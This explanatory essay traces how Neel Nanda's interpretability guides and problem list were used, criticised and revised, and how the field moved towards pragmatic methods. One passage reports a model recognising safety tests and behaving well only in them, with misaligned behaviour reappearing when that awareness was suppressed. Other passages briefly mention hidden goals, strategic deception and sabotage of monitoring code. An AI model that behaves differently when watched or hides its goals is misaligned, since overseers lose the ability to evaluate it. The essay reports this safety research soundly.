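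Problem 5.2, about the order of the phase changes, is less settled. *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) reports that transformers trained to add four numbers do not learn the digits from the units up, as people work them out. Some learning runs in reverse order and some in parallel. Nanda had suggested letting the model write the units first, which ought to make carrying easier, but models trained on reversed answers still did not learn the digits in the human order. The paper attributes the order to correlations in the data. If one of the numbers starts with a 9, for example, the total is likely to be large, so a model can make a useful guess at the leading digit from a single digit of the question. Knowing a single units digit doesn't help predict the final digit of the answer, because every value remains equally likely. But this doesn't explain why the order varied between Nanda and Lieberum's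 runs, and in Quirke and Barez's one-layer model the units digit quickly reached the lowest error of any digit.

It is unclear whether the list deserves credit for any of this, since Quirke could have found the puzzle without reading it. Quirke and Barez do not cite the list in the first paper. They cite Nanda and Lieberum's original write-up and thank the organiser of the hackathon, and Quirke's hackathon report also takes the puzzle from Nanda's earlier work. Quirke and Barez published the paper at ICLR 2024, a leading machine learning conference. A newcomer therefore did turn one of Nanda's puzzles into published research within about a year, which supports his claim that the field had accessible work left.

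### What the trackers record

Jay Bailey, a reader of the series, wanted to see all the problems in one place and sort them by difficulty, so he made the *200 Concrete Problems In Interpretability Spreadsheet*. It has one column for finished work and another where people can say what they are working on, to find collaborators and avoid duplicating work. A reader using the name Kunvar later built the Coda version, which adds filters and a column for requests for help. Between 14 April and 4 May 2023, Kunvar signed up for five of the superposition problems.

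In September 2025, about 19 of the spreadsheet's first 98 rows listed existing work. These were concentrated in the algorithmic tasks, where about a third of the rows had an entry. The 23 problems on toy language models had none, although many were graded B and one person signed up for one as late as 2025. It is easier to tell when a project on an algorithmic task is finished, because the task has a known right answer, while reverse engineering a neuron in a language model has no obvious end point.

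Some of the entries answer small questions. Problem 4.1 asks whether dropout, which switches off parts of a model at random during training, gives the individual coordinates of its internal values a special meaning. Lewis Smith tested this and concluded that it does. The result makes sense because dropout switches off individual coordinates, so rotating the space would change its effect. Other entries are partial or tentative. One contributor offers a "partial solution" to modular subtraction, and another links a paper that "may tackle" the problem of learning several tasks at once. Counting only complete solutions would give a figure well below 19.

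The count also misses some work because people have to report results in a comment, which Bailey then approves, and many researchers had no reason to report theirs. The row on reverse engineering the Othello model lists no existing work, although Nanda had found a simple linear representation of the board. The two trackers also differ. The Coda version gives an A grade to a problem about merging the weights of two trained models that Nanda graded C–D, so a beginner who filtered for easy problems would find a hard one.

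An entry shows that a piece of work fits a problem, but not that the list prompted it. The sign-ups are better evidence that people used the list to choose projects. One student wanted an Othello problem for a bachelor's thesis, and another took the problem of how models close brackets as a course project. One contributor reported preliminary hackathon work on how a model continues sequences such as "Monday, Tuesday", including evidence of an attention head that outputs the next item in several kinds of sequence. The contributor called the work "rushed and crude" and planned to continue it. Most sign-ups in the spreadsheet have no result beside them.

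### The case against toy tasks

Stephen Casper, an interpretability researcher at MIT, made the main criticism of this kind of work in 2023. He was worried partly because the field was drawing in large numbers of junior researchers. He argued that people need interpretability to find problems in high-stakes AI systems, yet researchers kept choosing tiny models and simple tasks and rarely explained their choice of tasks. If they try many tasks and publish only the ones that work, the successes are weak evidence of how well the methods work in general.

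Casper also thought that toy tasks remove the hardest part of interpretability research, coming up with a good hypothesis. A person can easily guess how a model might solve a problem with a simple solution. But people use neural networks for problems that they don't know how to solve by writing a program, and Casper expected the dangerous failures of advanced systems to have complicated causes too. He wanted toy work to continue but take up much less of the field's effort.

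Nanda had conceded part of this in advance, writing that he had picked the problems on which newcomers could most easily make progress and left out many important ones because they were less concrete. He called algorithmic tasks "interpretability on easy mode" and was less excited about them than about some other categories. He also worried that shallow insights into training dynamics might help companies build better models faster without helping anyone understand them.

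He defended toy models as good for practice and for checking methods. If researchers already know which algorithm a model uses, they can see whether a new technique finds it. He also thought a toy model could isolate something puzzling about larger models, as long as the researcher then checked the explanation on larger models. He defended the John and Mary circuit, another easy case, on the grounds that so few other circuits were known.

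The addition work supports both sides. Quirke started from the way people add and wrote down the essential parts of the method before he had looked inside a model, which is the advantage Casper complained about. But he and Barez then used their analysis to predict a failure, confirmed it and trained models that avoided it. Casper wanted interpretability to produce results like this, though on more important systems. Toy models are also not always easy to guess, since Nanda did not expect to find rotations in modular addition. Casper singled out that work as thorough enough to leave little room for doubt.

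Despite their disagreement, Casper thanked Nanda for discussions and for correcting a mistake in a draft. Both later co-wrote the field's 2025 list of open problems with Sharkey and colleagues.

### Nanda's notice of July 2024

Parts of the list soon became outdated. Many of the problems on features depend on Neuroscope, Nanda's website showing the texts that most activate each neuron in a range of models. In a 2023 talk, he told his audience to use a newer tool from OpenAI instead, because it was "just better".

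On 19 July 2024, Nanda added a notice to the top of the introduction. He wrote that the series was "fairly out of date" and that he no longer recommended it as a reliable source of problems worth working on. As an example, he noted that it did not discuss sparse autoencoders, which he then considered one of the more interesting areas. The omission affects a large part of the list because many of the 108 entries on superposition and features involve looking for features by studying neurons, and sparse autoencoders were a new way of finding features that no single neuron represents. He hoped to write a second version one day.

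The notice is in the introduction, so someone who goes straight to the spreadsheet can miss it. Volunteers kept signing up in the spreadsheet in August and September 2024, and again in January, April and May 2025. The April volunteer chose five-digit addition, whose row already linked to Quirke's explanation.

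## How the materials were used, and what Nanda advises now

The trackers record only people who took a problem from the list. Many more probably read the guide or watched a video without signing up for anything. The evidence about them comes from events, course projects and Nanda's own mentoring.

### Hackathons, courses and mentoring

Apart Research, which runs weekend hackathons on AI safety, used Nanda's materials within weeks of their release. In the condensed guide he wrote for its participants, he matched types of problem to their existing skills. Someone who wanted to avoid most of the coding could look up the texts that most activate a neuron, guess what it detects and test the guess on new text. He thought a small algorithmic task was the most likely to reach a satisfying end, while people who chose toy language models would make some progress but shouldn't expect to finish. The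 guide doesn't show how much the participants learned, but Quirke's work on addition is one good result from a hackathon that year.

Nanda rebuilt the fundamentals section of his 2022 guide around Callum McDougall's tutorials, which are part of ARENA's interpretability chapter. By 2025 he was recommending that chapter to beginners for most of their coding practice, from writing a transformer to patching. McDougall now works with him at DeepMind. ARENA's students may well have learned from Nanda's ideas without reading his guide.

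*From Zero to (Mechanistic) Interpretability* is a student's project write-up for a course by BlueDot, which teaches AI safety online. The student calls Nanda's resources "invaluable" and recommends his transformer videos. Using TransformerLens, the student trained a one-layer transformer with one attention head to reverse a list of eight numbers from 0 to 3 and add 1 to each, with 3 becoming 0. The model trained on 60,000 of the 65,536 possible lists and got all the rest right. Zeroing the attention output cut its accuracy to 29%, and zeroing the MLP output cut it to 18%. The student concluded that the head does the reversing and the MLP does the adding.

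Nanda wanted beginners to do projects like this, but this one has the kind of gap he warned about. The deletions show that the model needs both parts, but not that the parts divide the work this way. The student prints the attention weights for one example, in which the eight inputs together get only about 0.2% of the head's attention when the model produces the fifth output. That is odd if the head works by looking up the right input each time.

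A mentor might have caught this, and mentoring is the best-documented part of Nanda's influence. MATS's *Neel Nanda*, the programme's page on his stream, puts the number of his alumni at about 50. *Neel Nanda MATS Applications Open Due Aug 29* (2025) describes how he chose and trained one group:

1. Applicants spend about 12 hours on an interpretability problem of their choice and send him a write-up.
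2. About 32 of them get five paid weeks online, ending with a two-week research sprint in pairs.
3. About eight go on to 12 paid weeks in person, where Nanda meets each pair for an hour and a half a week while they write a paper.

Nanda says that people new to the field can often publish at a top conference within a few months this way. One alumnus, Joseph Bloom, has maintained TransformerLens and now heads the Model Transparency team at the UK's AI Security Institute. But the alumni passed a demanding selection process and had an expert to correct them, so their success is much better evidence for Nanda's mentoring than for his written materials.

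It is even harder to tell how much Nanda's 2022 materials contributed to the field's growth. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for 80,000 Hours in 2025, wrote that the field had grown from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years. Over the same period, AI companies hired interpretability researchers, funders gave grants to people changing careers, and the start-up Goodfire raised $50 million. New software made larger models easier to study. Nanda also noticed that his MATS scholars had become strikingly better within about six months, and he attributed much of this to the language models that helped them code. Separating the effect of his materials from these other changes would require a survey of how researchers got started.

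### The 2025 guide

In September 2025, Nanda published an updated guide to becoming a researcher in the field. It differs from his 2022 advice in almost every practical detail:

| | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning the basics | Four steps with tests; 35 to 100 hours, by his later guess | At most a month, or about 200 hours |
| First research | Build on a paper, take a listed problem or read widely | Throwaway projects of one to five days, for two to four weeks |
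| Core techniques | Mainly patching and direct logit attribution | Patching, linear probes, sparse autoencoders, and reading the texts that most activate a feature |
| Models | GPT-2 and other small models | Qwen3, with Gemma 3 and LLaMA 3.3 as alternatives |
| Help | Videos, template notebooks and the glossary | ARENA, the videos and language models |

Nanda now wants everyone to spend at most a month on the basics and then move on, whether or not they feel ready. That limit is twice the top of his old estimate. He thinks academics in particular tend to spend months reading before they write any code.

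Nanda recommends short projects because learners get feedback on some skills much sooner than on others. A bug in an experiment shows up within minutes or hours, but it takes weeks to find out whether dropping a project was wise, and months to find out whether a research idea was good. He therefore tells beginners to practise running experiments and interpreting the results, and to take their ideas from existing work, for instance by repeating and extending a published result. He advises them to try another approach if they have learned nothing in two hours. After a few weeks, they should move on to sprints of one or two weeks and drop each project at the end unless it is going very well.

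One exercise introduces steering, which means pushing a model's internal values in a chosen direction. The learner collects 32 happy prompts and 32 sad ones, runs them through a small model and saves the residual stream *x* at a middle layer. The steering vector *v* is the difference between the averages:

*v* = average *x* (happy) − average *x* (sad)

While the model writes new text, the learner changes the stream to

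*x′* = *x* + *αv*

and asks another language model to rate how happy the text sounds. The strength *α* matters a great deal, so the learner has to try several values. The exercise gives a measurable result in an afternoon or so, and the learner doesn't need to find a circuit first.

Language models now serve part of the glossary's purpose. Nanda suggests giving one a paper and asking it questions, or having it set exercises. Because models tend to flatter their users, he gets criticism of an explanation by pretending that someone else wrote it. In coding exercises, learners may use a chatbot as a tutor but shouldn't copy its code. In research, he wants them to rely heavily on AI coding tools, then rewrite the key experiments by hand if a model wrote most of the code. He expected this advice to become outdated quickly, and the models he named, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, already have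 successors.

Most of Nanda's views on how to learn have not changed since 2022. He still wants people to code early, run many small experiments and choose a first project without agonising over it. He still recommends his two videos on building a transformer to anyone unsure where to begin, and he suggests the recordings of his own research as examples of how fast to work.

Nanda has sharpened his warnings about false results, and now treats excitement as a reason to doubt a result. If half of all results are true, and 10% of the true ones and 30% of the false ones look exciting, then only a quarter of the exciting results are true. These percentages are invented, but excitement is a reason for doubt whenever false results are more likely than true ones to look exciting.

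The 2025 guide mentions neither the glossary nor the list of 200 problems. For an overview of open questions, Nanda recommends the review by Sharkey and colleagues, which *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published in September 2025. He advises readers not to defer to it too much, since its 29 authors are opinionated and each wrote their own sections. Beginners will also find it less convenient than the 2022 list, where they could pick out the problems graded A.

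### Three fads

Nanda says the field has fads. A line of research is popular for a year or so and makes some progress, then runs into limits, and most researchers move on. Newcomers who are catching up on older papers may not notice. He names three:

- **Toy models trained on algorithmic tasks**, including his own work on modular addition. He thinks researchers have learned the main lesson, that such models are sometimes interpretable, and he doubts that more specific findings will carry over to real models.
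- **Finding circuits by intervening on heads and layers**, as in the John and Mary paper. Once researchers had found the components responsible for a task, they often had nowhere to go next, because a head or layer may have no single clear meaning. He still teaches patching, but he wants any new circuit to reveal something deeper about the model.
- **Incremental work on sparse autoencoders**, such as small design improvements or papers that simply try them on a new task. He includes papers he worked on himself and admits that others may disagree with this one.

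Algorithmic tasks and circuits in real language models made up about a fifth of the 2022 list. Only 14 months before the verdict on sparse autoencoders, Nanda had cited their absence from the list as an example of what was wrong with it. A July 2024 update would probably have led newcomers to follow the next fad.

Nanda doesn't apply the warning to practice projects, where the aim is to learn. The volunteer who chose five-digit addition in April 2025 could have learned a lot from it, even with little chance of finding anything new.

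Instead of the fads, Nanda recommends work with a practical test. In one study he admires, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal and had several teams compete to find it. Teams using interpretability came first and third, and a team that did not look inside the model came second. Nanda calls the result a bit ambiguous, but he likes the design because a technique that reveals something real should help a team win.

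### Why Nanda changed his aim

In the 2025 guide, Nanda calls the dream of completely reverse engineering a model "basically doomed". He thinks models have some understandable high-level structure that drives their important actions, plus a very long tail of minor rules of thumb. A researcher can usually ignore the tail when explaining why a model took one harmful action, but not when trying to guarantee that it will never deceive anyone.

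He also now defines mechanistic interpretability more broadly, as any attempt to understand a model by using its internals, whether or not the result is an algorithm. In a 2025 recording by 80,000 Hours, he called himself a "big convert" to probes, a simple and "really boring" technique that works.

His team announced the same change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), written by Nanda, Josh Engels, Arthur Conmy, Lewis Smith and four others. Smith is apparently the same person who answered the dropout question on the list of 200. The team was disappointed by the progress towards full understanding. Superposition and self-repair (the general name for what the backup name movers do) remained problems. Modern models had also become harder to trace because they write long chains of reasoning and use tools.

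The team's main example comes from Anthropic. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour, the measured rate fell to zero because the model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well in them. Researchers recorded the model's internal values on two prompts, one about being in a test and one about talking to a real user, then subtracted the difference while the model ran. Misaligned behaviour reappeared at a rate of roughly 8%. In a talk that week, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) stressed that the field's more elaborate methods had not helped and that a single pair of prompts had been enough.

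This is an example of a useful result obtained without much understanding, though 8% may not be the true rate, because subtracting a vector can have side effects. The team considers it a core difficulty to show that such a change in behaviour comes from the model no longer representing the situation as a test.

The team drew a similar lesson from its own year of work on sparse autoencoders. For the first half of 2024, it measured how accurately the autoencoders reconstructed a model's internal values. The scores improved, but nobody knew how low the error had to be for the method to be useful. The team learned more from trying to use the autoencoders. It had predicted that detectors built from their features would work better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. The autoencoders did help researchers find things they weren't looking for, such as signs that a model represents whether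 it knows facts about a person or thing.

The team now asks researchers to choose a "proxy task", an objective test on today's models that tracks progress towards a safety goal. The team accepts that such a test can mislead. For example, a lie detector that catches a model only when it writes "I should lie now" would do well on an easy benchmark but miss strategic deception.

### The case for full understanding

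Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, wrote a reply, *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), and thanked Nanda for comments on a draft. He compares pragmatic methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. Each experiment gives a little information, but the overall picture can be wrong. Full understanding would be like using a debugger, which exposes mistaken assumptions the programmer didn't know about. Gao also expects future AI systems to differ greatly from current ones, so developers who don't know why a safety method works can't tell when it will stop working.

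Gao disputes that researchers get no feedback when they pursue full understanding. They can check, for example, whether a circuit still explains a behaviour after they remove everything outside it. The John and Mary circuit has 26 heads with 64 channels each, or 1,664 channels. His team's newer method explains behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because his team trains new models that are easier to interpret, while Wang and colleagues studied an existing one. Gao acknowledges this and expects the method can be extended to existing models. He also admits that every current technique scores zero on the strictest tests researchers have devised.

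A commenter on Gao's essay objected that the goal is impossible as stated, because a model contains more detail about the world than anyone could hold in mind. The commenter added that the answer to even one narrow question could be wrong because of something hidden elsewhere in the model. Another commenter defended the goal on safety grounds. If developers use a crude warning sign to improve a model, they may end up with one that still has the problem but no longer shows the sign, whereas full understanding might let them fix the cause.

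The disagreement is partly about how to divide the field's effort. Nanda's team calls full reverse engineering one bet among several and does not want it to stop. But Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from its long-term aim of fully understanding models' mechanisms towards work that can help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason for the shift is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their output catches fewer problems.

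In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, whose video had inspired Nanda's first walkthrough, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers, including himself, had misread the early evidence for superposition. The famous example came from an image model in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. He now says that no later part of the model uses that combination. When he retrained the model with ordinary improvements to its design, 99 to 100% of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. He estimates that about 90% of the units he audited in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function.

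Cammarata's colleagues at Goodfire supported him the following month. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found that neurons are sparse and predictable and that people can describe them concisely. Nanda publicly disagrees with Cammarata and thinks the claim stretches the word "readable" too far, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026). Cammarata accepts that his figure depends on what counts as one job. Even if he is right about each neuron, researchers would still have to work out what thousands of them compute together.

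The dispute affects which parts of Nanda's old advice are worth following for a newcomer. If Cammarata is right, the many problems on the 2022 list that involve studying neurons directly would become attractive again, and the glossary's explanation of superposition would need correcting where it deals with neurons. The glossary's argument that GPT-2 Small has far more tokens than dimensions could still hold, because it concerns the residual stream.

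### Too many newcomers?

Casper worried about junior researchers partly because they were joining a field with few practical results. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie made a broader attack in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023), which started as a critique of a list of ways the research might reduce risk. He thanked Nanda for feedback and warned readers that he had deliberately overstated some claims to start a discussion.

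The criticism came up again when Nanda's team announced its new approach. One commenter, who had left interpretability out of a published list of problems in machine learning safety, thanked Nanda for changing course openly but said the disappointing outcome was "entirely foreseeable". In this commenter's view, interpretability had dominated for years partly because the safety community deferred too much to Chris Olah. If so, Nanda's free courses and lists made the problem worse by bringing in people who might have worked on something more useful.

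Others still think full understanding is worth the effort. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, an essay on a Stanford website, argues that neural networks ought to be easier to understand than living things, because people designed them and can inspect every part. It adds that biologists have not given up. The comparison is a reason to keep trying, but it does not settle how many safety researchers should work on it.

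Nanda's team gives a more practical answer, which is that people trained in interpretability can use their skills elsewhere. For example, if a model puts a security hole in a company's monitoring code, someone has to find out whether it was confused or acting deliberately. Experience of testing rival explanations helps with this, even when the evidence comes from changing prompts. This makes the newcomers' training less of a waste, though it doesn't show that learning interpretability was the best preparation.

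Nanda concedes part of the point in his 2025 guide. He tells readers who care mainly about safety to check whether a more neglected area appeals to them. He thinks two such areas, AI control and scalable oversight, get too little attention compared with his own field. AI control aims to prevent harm even from a model that is trying to cause it, and scalable oversight aims to supervise models on tasks that people find hard to check.
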